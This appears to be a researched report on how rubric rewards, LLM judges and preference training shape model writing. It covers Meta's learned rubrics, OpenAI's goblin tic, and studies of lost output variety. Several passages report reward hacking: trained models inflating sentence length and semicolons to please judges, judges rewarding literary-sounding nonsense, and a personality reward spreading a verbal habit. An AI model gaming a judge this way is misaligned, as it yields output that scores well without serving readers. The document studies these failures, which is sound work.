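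The third column is the fairest evidence of progress, because Qwen never trained on those rubrics and the researchers designed them to expose its remaining faults. Qwen's score there rose from 8.4 to 9.6, matching Opus 5.5. Its narrow lead in the overall ranking comes from the first set of rubrics, which it had trained on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics may still be biased towards their model and do not fully capture expert quality.

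The second column shows a problem for the method, because eight of the ten models tested, including Qwen before any training, scored above the human authors on those rubrics. The preference for machine text that the researchers set out to remove had returned, possibly because a rubric learned from one model's faults doesn't catch another's.

### Stories and Wikipedia articles

For fiction, the model read about 2,500 words of a public-domain novel and wrote roughly the next 300 in the same voice. The rubrics came from novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners. Li and colleagues chose these writers' less popular books where they could, and dropped any passage a model could recite from memory. For Wikipedia, the model wrote a section of an article that the site's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". Each task had one round of training.

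| Writer | Stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Human original | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen before training | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen after training | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Best other model | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

The starting rubrics for stories already favoured the novelists by 0.16 points, so the complete reversal seen with papers does not extend to fiction. A rubric also has less to list for a novel. After three revisions, the novelists' lead grew to 2.77 points. The human writers' lead on Wikipedia never passed 1.07, which left a smaller difference for training to use. The researchers also blame the judge used in training, since even a good rubric needs a capable judge. When Qwen3.5-27B applied the learned rubrics itself, it still scored machine stories and Wikipedia sections above the human ones, while three stronger judges did not.

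The story scores also did not reflect a change in style. Li and colleagues measured surface features of the continuations with a short program. In another run, they multiplied the rubric reward by a factor that fell when 12 of these features differed too much from those of the original passage.

| | Novelists | Qwen before | Qwen after | Qwen after, with the surface factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
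| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Story score | 10 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Rubric training doubled the length of Qwen's sentences and multiplied its semicolons by almost ten, taking both well above the novelists' levels. The model seems to have learned an exaggerated form of literary prose. The surface factor corrected most of this without changing the rubric score, so the judge had apparently not penalized 27-word sentences. The novelists also used about ten times as many dashes as the untrained model, so the popular rule against dashes would have moved the model further from them.

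### Thirty-eight blind choices

All of these scores come from language models. Li and colleagues also ran two small blind tests, with themselves as the readers. They preferred the trained Qwen model to the untrained one 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 to 1 on stories. They found that the untrained model's stories were full of stock similes and followed the author's style poorly, and that its paper sections were unfocused and too detailed.

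According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work by claiming to have "solved the AI slop problem", where "slop" means low-quality machine text. That is a broad claim to base on 38 choices. If the choices were independent, 16 wins out of 18 would be compatible with a true preference rate anywhere from about 65% to 99%. Chance probably doesn't explain either result, but the selection of readers is a bigger concern because they had designed the method and knew what it rewarded. They could have recognised the trained model by its restraint, and they may share the tastes built into the rubrics.

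### A blogger's paragraph

The essay *On Slop* describes a similar failure at a much smaller scale. Its author, who drafts posts with Claude, took a clumsy paragraph about how improbable Arnold Schwarzenegger's several careers are and reduced it to a list of points. The author then had a model write up the points five times and asked an LLM judge to pick the best version. The winner opened with "Here's the puzzle" and ended "And yet there he is", and the author thought it worse than the original. In a blind ranking of human paragraphs against model rewrites, the author preferred the human text in 90% of cases and the judge did so in 5%.

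One suggested explanation is that the judge rates the style it was supposed to catch highly because it learned to write that way. However, the figures reflect only one person's taste, and that person recognised some of the human paragraphs and admits to being a less than ideal evaluator.

The author repaired the text using a program that counted known verbal habits and rejected any edit that added to them, along with a panel of critics, each looking for one kind of fault in the reasoning. In a blind test on 40 new paragraphs, the author chose the repaired text over the human text about as often as chance would predict. Removing the habits made the repaired example acceptable, but the author still called it "a bit flat".

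### Nonsense with a literary sound

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how highly language models would rate nonsensical prose. He published a first experiment in August 2025 and later extended it to OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP report, describes how he started with three short, plain sentences about a man who notices a surveillance camera while walking in the rain. He then added words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and repeatedly asked the models to rate the versions out of 10 for literary quality.

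The models consistently rated nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. One of the most extreme versions, which scored well, begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the models' evaluation of it. If a developer used such a judge to train a writing model, the model could easily earn reward by piling up ominous nouns.

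Heilig's work had not been peer-reviewed when AFP reported it, and it covers only OpenAI's models. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, told AFP that people might not be so different from the models. Many readers have admired prose they could not follow, and only human ratings of the same sentences would show whether the models are worse judges. Heilig also noticed that newer models called some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that OpenAI had adjusted them to recognise his test.

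*What is Good?* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about LLM judges. It weakened one feature of literary passages at a time and found that two models were much more sensitive to structure and voice than to vocabulary. This result and Heilig's can both be true, because Heilig's extreme sentences are fragments with a very strong voice, and a judge that responds to voice could rate them highly. *What is Good?* also found that the models' stated reasons did not always match their scores. This matters for Meta's method because Kimi revised the instructions partly based on such reasons.

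### Is the human version better by definition?

Meta's method assumes that the expert's text is better than the machine's. The model that revises the instructions succeeds whenever judges favour the human sections more often, whether the new instructions reward good judgement or just a harmless human habit. The original finding, that judges preferred the machine's sections in up to 84.6% of comparisons, shows that the judges were wrong only if the human sections were better. Li and colleagues report no blind test in which people compared the two.

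The 13 papers used to learn and test the rubrics counted as expert writing because a model, Muse Spark 1.1, had rated them highest for writing among 400. The stories and Wikipedia articles are more reliable examples of expert writing, since prize committees and human editors had endorsed them.

Kimi never saw either version of a section, and the model that generated each rubric saw only the rest of the paper, so neither could simply reward the original's wording. The study also compared GPT-5.6's replacements with the original sections in papers of different quality. The human lead was 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for middling ones and 0.37 for weak ones. If the rubrics only detected human authorship, the lead should have been about the same in all three groups. This difference is the best evidence that the rubrics measure quality, although the quality ratings again seem to have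 come from Muse Spark.

The blind tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on the assumption. Qwen wrote both versions, so there was no human text to favour, and readers still chose the version trained on the rubrics. The rubrics therefore reward at least some things these readers value. Readers weren't offered the human originals, so the tests can't show that the originals were better than the machine sections that beat them, or that the trained model writes nearly as well as an expert.

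In one comparison of human and machine fiction, readers' preferences varied with their literary training. Revista Bula's *ChatGPT aprendeu a imitar Haruki Murakami, Salman Rushdie e Kazuo Ishiguro* reports on the experiment, in which Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had writers and ChatGPT imitate well-known authors. Before ChatGPT was fine-tuned on those authors' books, readers with literary training had an estimated 19.3% chance of preferring the quality of its prose, compared with 62.1% for university-educated readers without that training.

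Sears and Skolnick Weisberg also found that general readers preferred machine fiction. According to Politis' *Η πολυτέλεια της ανθρώπινης υπογραφής*, they gave 1,682 Americans one short story each, and readers rated the stories by GPT-4 higher for quality and for how absorbing they were. The study used only three pairs of stories. Readers also gave higher ratings to any story labelled as human, whoever had written it, so a comparison of this kind has to hide the source. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Menschen mögen KI-Geschichten lieber*, which appears to cover the same research, reports the suggestion that machine stories are clearer and less complex.

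Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* that the way developers train language models leads them to produce kitsch. They found that readers judged machine stories kitschier once the analysis allowed for what each reader meant by the word. This could explain why machine writing gets high ratings even though people often complain that it feels hollow, since kitsch is easy to like at first sight and most raters judge it then.

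LLM judges can agree with the specialists if their criteria favour the same qualities. In *SAGE*, Wang and Zhou (2026) had language models assess 50 canonical stories, 30 pulp stories and 20 machine-written ones for their treatment of culture, emotion and philosophical questions. In a later version of the work, *SAGE* (2026), the machine-written stories scored below the pulp fiction on all three. The judges may have recognised some of the classics, and nobody has checked their scores against those of human literary experts.

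Calling one text better than another therefore requires saying for which readers. A company that wants stories most people enjoy on first reading could reasonably accept an ordinary LLM judge's preference for machine prose. A company that wants papers specialists will respect has good reason to anchor its rubric to specialists' work, as Meta did. But this also limits how much the model can improve, because if it wrote an introduction that was better than the author's, the learning procedure would treat the higher score as an error to correct.

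Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, avoid this by asking experts about the model's current output. They train the model against a stand-in for the experts' judgement, stop when it starts to exploit the stand-in's mistakes, then update the stand-in with fresh expert feedback on a small number of answers. This lets the experts prefer the model's version when it is better, but the developer has to keep paying them to read new answers.

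## How a reward for playful style taught ChatGPT to mention goblins

A reward meant to capture someone's taste can end up favouring a single word. In late 2025, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT had started using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, traces the habit to a reward for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. It does not mention any rater or developer who asked for goblins.

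### From a verbal tic to one personality

OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, and it did not find the increases especially alarming.

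The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Gizmodo reported that some users complained "goblin" came up in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI looked at which answers contained the words. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, each with its own system prompt, or standing instructions to the model. For the Nerdy personality, OpenAI instructed the model to be a "playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The published excerpt of the prompt does not mention creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

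OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. The blogger andreea replies in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that internet culture could have supplied the words and the reward could have amplified them. "Gremlin" began as British air force slang for unexplained faults in aircraft, and programmers have long blamed bugs on similar creatures. A model trained on technical writing would therefore use such words occasionally even without the reward.

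### How the audit found the reward

OpenAI suspected that the goblin mentions came from the part of training that taught the model to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers the model gave during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. It then looked for a reward signal that tended to score the answers with those words higher.

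Comparing answers to the same task helps avoid wrongly blaming a reward for goblins. Fantasy stories contain many goblins and might earn high scores for other reasons, which could skew a comparison across all tasks. Suppose the model answers one question about a broken printer 16 times, and four of the answers blame a gremlin. If a reward for correctness averages 0.70 for those four and for the other twelve, it is not encouraging gremlins. If the Nerdy reward averages 0.62 for the four and 0.55 for the other twelve, it may be encouraging them. With β at 0.1, even that small gap would double the odds that an answer blames a gremlin.

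The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately, scoring answers with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The company does not say how many datasets it audited or how large the differences were. The percentage would fit 16 datasets out of 21, and if those were independent, chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about 1.3% of the time. Hundreds of datasets would practically rule out chance.

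The audit also can't show whether the word itself raised the score. Answers that mention a gremlin may be more playful throughout, and the reward may have responded to that. Training would make gremlins more common in either case. OpenAI could have separated the two explanations by scoring the same answer with and without the word, as Zhang and colleagues did with bold text.

### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

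OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but it found that during training, mentions of the words rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 3%, the share of other answers mentioning them might have risen from 0.01% to 0.03%. Ordinary answers could therefore mention goblins more often while most mentions still came from Nerdy answers.

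This spread can happen because the same weights produce the answers to all prompts, so an adjustment that makes mentions of goblins more likely under one prompt can make them more likely under the rest. The formula for the training target does not predict the spread, because it sets the odds separately for each prompt. Under that formula, a reward that applies only under the Nerdy prompt leaves the target for every other prompt unchanged.

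*Inoculation Prompting* describes what looks like the opposite effect. A model was fine-tuned on examples that showed an unwanted trait, with a short added instruction asking for that trait. When tested without the instruction, it showed the trait much less than a model trained on the same examples without the instruction. The usual explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the trait, so the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. The Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness, which only loosely explains mentioning goblins, so it may have been a weak inoculation, though it may still have limited their spread a little. Goblins might have spread further with the same reward and no Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI did not train a model that way for comparison.

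The habit could also return through the training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which mention creatures. The model then mentions creatures more often in the answers it writes during training. Developers use some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model still more likely to mention creatures.

Suppose that one answer in 10,000 mentions a goblin, and that each round of rewards triples the rate. Every new model would finish at 3 in 10,000 if it started from clean examples. But if each model starts from the previous model's answers, the rate rises to 3, 9 and then 27 in 10,000 over three generations. Removing the reward would then stop the growth, but the rate would stay at 27 in 10,000 until someone cleaned the examples.

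OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. This is consistent with the loop, but andreea points out that OpenAI does not say how much of the fine-tuning data came from models. Without that figure, it's hard to tell how much the loop added to the direct effect of the reward.

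A controlled experiment shows that a small share of the training data can be enough to teach a model such a habit. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) took the answers used to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B and rewrote those for 5% of prompts to mention goblins. For 5% of the prompts in the DPO data, they made the preferred answer mention goblins and the rejected one neutral. The model then discussed goblins in 50% of its answers to a set of benchmark tasks. The experiment had no equivalent of the Nerdy prompt, so it does not test whether a habit spreads beyond the personality it was learned under.

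### The remedies and their order

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, after launching GPT-5.4. Creature words then became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of the model that reasons before it answers. This drop did not require a change to the model's weights. If Nerdy users switched to ordinary answers and the earlier percentages still held, retiring the personality would by itself have removed about two thirds of goblin mentions.

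The company also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. These steps address both parts of the loop, but they came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. It prohibited any mention of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures that were not clearly relevant to the user's request. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction discourages the words without changing what the model learned. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without it, for users who want the model to mention creatures.

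People outside OpenAI found the habit in some places and not in others. Gizmodo reported that a Google employee's chat logs showed an agent running on GPT-5.5 using "goblin" in several messages on a single day. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes the operators of Chatbot Arena, who posted a chart of GPT models' use of creature words over time and said they did not instruct the models to avoid those words.

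That post also reports tests of five GPT models, which produced few goblins. Asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did. Only 2 of 50 replies about fantasy and adventure mentioned goblins. The post took this as evidence that the goblins did not come from human feedback, though OpenAI had not yet published its explanation. One-word answers leave no room for a metaphor, and none of the tests asked for a playful style. One reader, who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and told it that they enjoyed the goblins, saw them in every other reply.

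The same tests suggest that the Codex prompt had side effects. When asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without the Codex prompt and "good" all ten times with it. The prompt contains many other instructions, so the one about goblins may not have caused the change.

OpenAI's account stops at GPT-5.5. There appears to be no published count of goblin mentions for any later model, so it isn't known whether removing the reward and filtering the data worked.

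### What kind of reward it was

Before OpenAI explained the habit, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of raters must have loved goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their influence. Mother Jones also says human evaluators ranked the playful responses highly. OpenAI says only that the reward was designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, so the scores could have come from a reward model or an LLM judge instead.

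New guidelines for human raters would not stop a model from picking up a habit like mentioning goblins if the reward came from an LLM judge that treated odd metaphors as a sign of personality.

OpenAI's explanation fits the available evidence well. Mentions of goblins were concentrated in the personality that the reward was meant to encourage, the reward tended to favour responses containing them, and they rose together in responses with the Nerdy prompt and in those without it. But the internal figures all come from OpenAI, and andreea objects that the company gives no absolute rates, margins of error or breakdown by type of task. OpenAI also doesn't report training two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without, which would show how much of the increase the reward caused.

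### Habits that a word search would miss

andreea also argues that filtering words treats a symptom. If the reward favoured a certain kind of quirkiness, a model without goblins may express it through another marker, such as a recurring joke or sentence pattern. Filtering is also difficult to do well, because someone has to distinguish a verbal tic from a legitimate mention of a frog.

This criticism is weaker because OpenAI removed the reward as well as filtering words, so training no longer encourages the model to find a substitute. However, the fine-tuning data may still contain other habits the model learned from the same reward, and a search for creatures will not find them. OpenAI's first investigation began with complaints about overfamiliarity, and OpenAI does not say in its account whether that problem went away.

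The essay *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that people noticed this case only because the habit involved a single noun that anyone could search for. A shift in formatting, or in how a model frames ambiguous questions, would be much harder to spot. The essay concludes that rewards probably affect behaviour outside their intended settings much more often than the known cases suggest. That is plausible, but no one knows how many cases have gone unnoticed.

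Developers can look for some of these habits without first choosing a word to search for. Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They found groups of features that were more active in the preferred answers of a preference dataset than in the rejected ones, and predicted that training would strengthen them. These predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed across the whole dataset, but 58% for habits tied to a particular kind of prompt. Some of those prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to produce a visible change. A habit that starts under one personality could therefore be harder to predict than one that appears throughout the data.

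### Whether the goblins were a fault

Not everyone wanted the goblins removed. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) ended with "Keep AI weird, I say", and OpenAI acknowledged that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. Calling an oven a filthy little goblin is livelier than saying it needs cleaning, and a rater who preferred that answer would not have been obviously wrong.

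The problem was repetition. A comparison that surprises someone once becomes a formula when it appears in many conversations, on topics as different as ovens and software. As with Sparrow's rules, scoring one answer at a time can't reveal this repetition.

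## How much variety preference training removes

Researchers have measured how repetitive models are by comparing many answers from the same models before and after tuning, and from different companies' models. Tuned models give less varied answers than base models. Preference training's share of this loss is harder to determine, because supervised fine-tuning comes first and often removes more variety.

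### Better summaries that were more alike

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early, careful comparison of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is preference training with a reward model. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further against a reward model based on about 64,000 human comparisons. GPT-4 judged the summaries against reference summaries. The preference-trained model did better than the supervised one on both Reddit posts and news articles, though neither model had trained on news articles. On a second task, instruction following, the preference-trained model's advantage was greatest on requests with several steps, which were the least like its training data.

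To measure variety, the researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They counted distinct word sequences and compared sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Preference training substantially lowered variety on both measures but hardly changed a third, how often summaries contradicted one another. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model, summaries of different posts stayed about as varied as before, so the reward model's scoring can't fully explain the increased similarity.

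These results cover only short summaries. The researchers found no meaningful difference in variety for the instruction-following models, and suspected that their measures did not suit longer answers. They also compared preference training only with supervised fine-tuning, so their figures don't show how much variety fine-tuning had already removed from the base model. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later found that the two steps affect different kinds of variety, one in the model's next-token predictions and another in its finished answers.

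### Random numbers, games and short poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base Llama 3.1 model with four tuned versions of it, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three versions came from Tulu 3, an open training recipe, and the fourth was Meta's own.

The simplest task was to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10. Each model did this 1,500 times. The base models slightly favoured 7, as people do. The tuned models favoured it much more, and their choices were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' choices. Meta's tuned version picked 7 most of the time.

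When the researchers asked for ten numbers at once, the totals for each number became more even, and three of the 70-billion-parameter tuned models came closer to an even spread than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from 11 numbers contain about three repeats on average. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, while the tuned models' most often had none.

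Two games tested whether this predictability puts a model at a disadvantage. The opponent could see the probability of each of the model's possible moves and always countered the most likely one. The table shows the larger models' wins minus losses as a percentage of rounds.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
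| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, with DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both made the model easier to beat. DPO had the larger effect in rock paper scissors, while supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect in hide and seek.

West and Potts also ran a small poetry contest, which tested novelty rather than variety. People compared four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, with five poems per topic from the base model and from each of two tuned models. They judged a base-model poem the most original on all four topics, the most pleasant on none, and their favorite on one. One base-model poem about coffee began "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while one from a tuned model began "In brewed aroma delight takes flight". Across the contests, people's overall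 preferences correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08. If raters for preference training have similar tastes, their choices do little to reward originality.

Four topics are too few to support a firm conclusion. The researchers also kept sampling until each model had produced 20 four-line poems, so the comparison doesn't show how often the base model failed to produce one.

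### Twenty models and eight people

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compared tuned models with people, using 1,100 requests that invite different answers, such as asking for a riddle or the best car of 2023. Two answers counted as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so retelling a story with new names didn't count. A classifier trained on the researchers' labels applied this rule, and it matched their labels on 79% of test pairs.

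When given the same request ten times, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 different answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five sample answers about the best car, while eight people named eight different cars. Those people were the researchers themselves, all from one university, so a broader group would probably have varied more.

Small models gave more varied answers. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters averaged 6.74 different answers in ten, more than twice as many as GPT-4o. But it scored only 2.81 out of 10 on a measure combining quality with novelty, against GPT-4o's 3.27, so many of its extra answers must have been poor.

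NoveltyBench included no base models, so it doesn't show what tuning removed. It also compares one model with a group of people. NoveltyBench acknowledges that one person asked repeatedly for the best car would probably keep naming the same one.

### The same answer from different companies

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked whether using several models would restore the variety that one model lacks. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, and measured the answers' similarity with sentence embeddings. Identical answers would score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers to that request had an average similarity above 0.8.

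Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared phrases such as "sleek, without compromising" in descriptions of a phone case. The researchers suggested that the models may share data or have been trained on text from other models, but they could not establish the cause because companies keep their training details private.

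Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are the wrong comparison, because two metaphors about time will share a subject, vocabulary and format even if their ideas differ. When the researchers compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains under the fairer comparison.

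Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had plotted models' metaphors about time and described two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models. Of these, 80.5% used a river, 13.6% used a weaver, and the rest used many less common images, including pickpockets and glaciers. In data that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 other models, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. Metaphors about time were also among the least varied of those on the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

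The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* makes softer claims than its critics quote. It describes the clusters as two prominent regions of a plot and says unrelated answers give only a sense of scale. The paper and its critics therefore agree that the models often converge. But when 80% or 90% of metaphors use a river, it matters how many people would also have chosen a river, and neither study collected answers from people.

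### Which stage removes the variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed a model through its training, which neither of the other studies did. They used Olmo 3, whose developers have released copies of the model from each stage. They sampled 16 answers per request on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and stories, and used sentence embeddings to measure how much the answers varied in meaning.

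The table shows the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety. The Think version reasons before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. The last row averages several versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
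| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Only the DPO column shows the effect of preference training, because the reinforcement learning mostly rewarded answers that a program could check. In both versions, supervised fine-tuning removed more variety than DPO did.

The choice of training examples probably affected how much variety the models lost. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by only two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, trained on examples from a wider range of sources, and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. DPO then removed more variety from Instruct than from Think, perhaps because Think had little left. These existing models differ in several ways, so comparing them can't prove that the data caused the difference.

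*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a different family of models. It measured the variety of poems by Tulu 3 at 70 billion parameters. The base model scored 45.4%, and the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the total loss therefore happened before any training on preference data, though DPO still nearly halved the remaining score.

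A user might not notice the loss from the wording, because the tuned models told much the same stories in different words. On Olmo's story-writing task, the Think version's variety of vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The estimated number of really different stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

Some of the lost variety was worth losing, because base models' answers differ partly in the mistakes they make. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the drop in variety remained when they counted only correct answers. The figure was 83% on a test of following precise instructions but only 38% on a set of programming problems, so most of the apparent loss on the programming problems came from the model making fewer errors.

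### Why a taste for familiar text reduces variety

Preference training could narrow a model's answers even if every rater judged carefully. Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute this to typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text. They cite psychological research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure and find statements more believable when they are easy to process.

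A base model's probability for an answer is a convenient measure of how typical it is. Suppose the reward is the answer's real usefulness, u, plus a bonus for typicality:

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α · log p₀(y | x)

Here p₀ is the base model's probability for answer y to prompt x, and α (alpha) is the strength of the bias. The optimum of preference training multiplies p₀ by exp(r/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The exponential of (α/β) · log p₀ is p₀ raised to the power α/β, so the two powers of p₀ combine:

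p(y | x) = p₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to one. Without the bias, α is zero and equally useful answers keep their original proportions. When α is positive, the exponent exceeds 1 and the most common of them becomes more likely at the expense of the others.

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes about coffee, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 3.

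| Joke | Base probability | Cubed | After dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

The chance that two users get the same joke rises from 38% to 64%, although no rater thought joke A was funnier.

The derivation assumes that preference training starts from the base model. In practice it usually starts from the supervised model, so the typicality bonus would multiply that model's probabilities by p₀^(α/β). Familiar answers would still gain probability, but the result would no longer be a simple power of the base model's probabilities.

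### Evidence for the bias, and its size

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 when they measured typicality with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and at 0.65 with another base model.

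This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but familiarity may not be the only reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear sentence is more probable than a muddled one, so some of the measured bias could be a reasonable preference for better writing.

The estimate also doesn't show how large the effect on variety is, because it uses the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer. For a joke of 30 tokens, 0.57 per token corresponds to an α of only 0.019. With β at 0.1, the exponent would be 1.19 and the three jokes would have probabilities of about 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18, close to their original values. Typicality bias may therefore be real but not the main cause of mode collapse.

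### Asking for several answers at once

The same researchers proposed verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no training. The user asks the model for several answers and the probability of each, for example five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. A model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but its most typical response to a request for a distribution should be a range of different jokes.

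When prompted for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three stories about a woman called Elara who vanishes and leaves Liam behind. With verbalized sampling, it wrote stories about an email from an old friend, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

The method increased measured variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 across poems, stories and jokes. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

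| Task | One answer per request | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities helped more with poems and stories.

An independent test found no clear benefit from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested models on simple questions with many valid answers, allowed up to 100 answers per question, and measured the share of valid answers each model listed. A plain request for all the answers, placed in the user's message, reached 92% with a small Llama model and 93% with GPT-4o. The original verbalized-sampling prompt reached 89% and 78%. Placement explains part of the difference, since the plain request also did worse as a system prompt. The answers were factual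 lists, so the result may not apply to stories.

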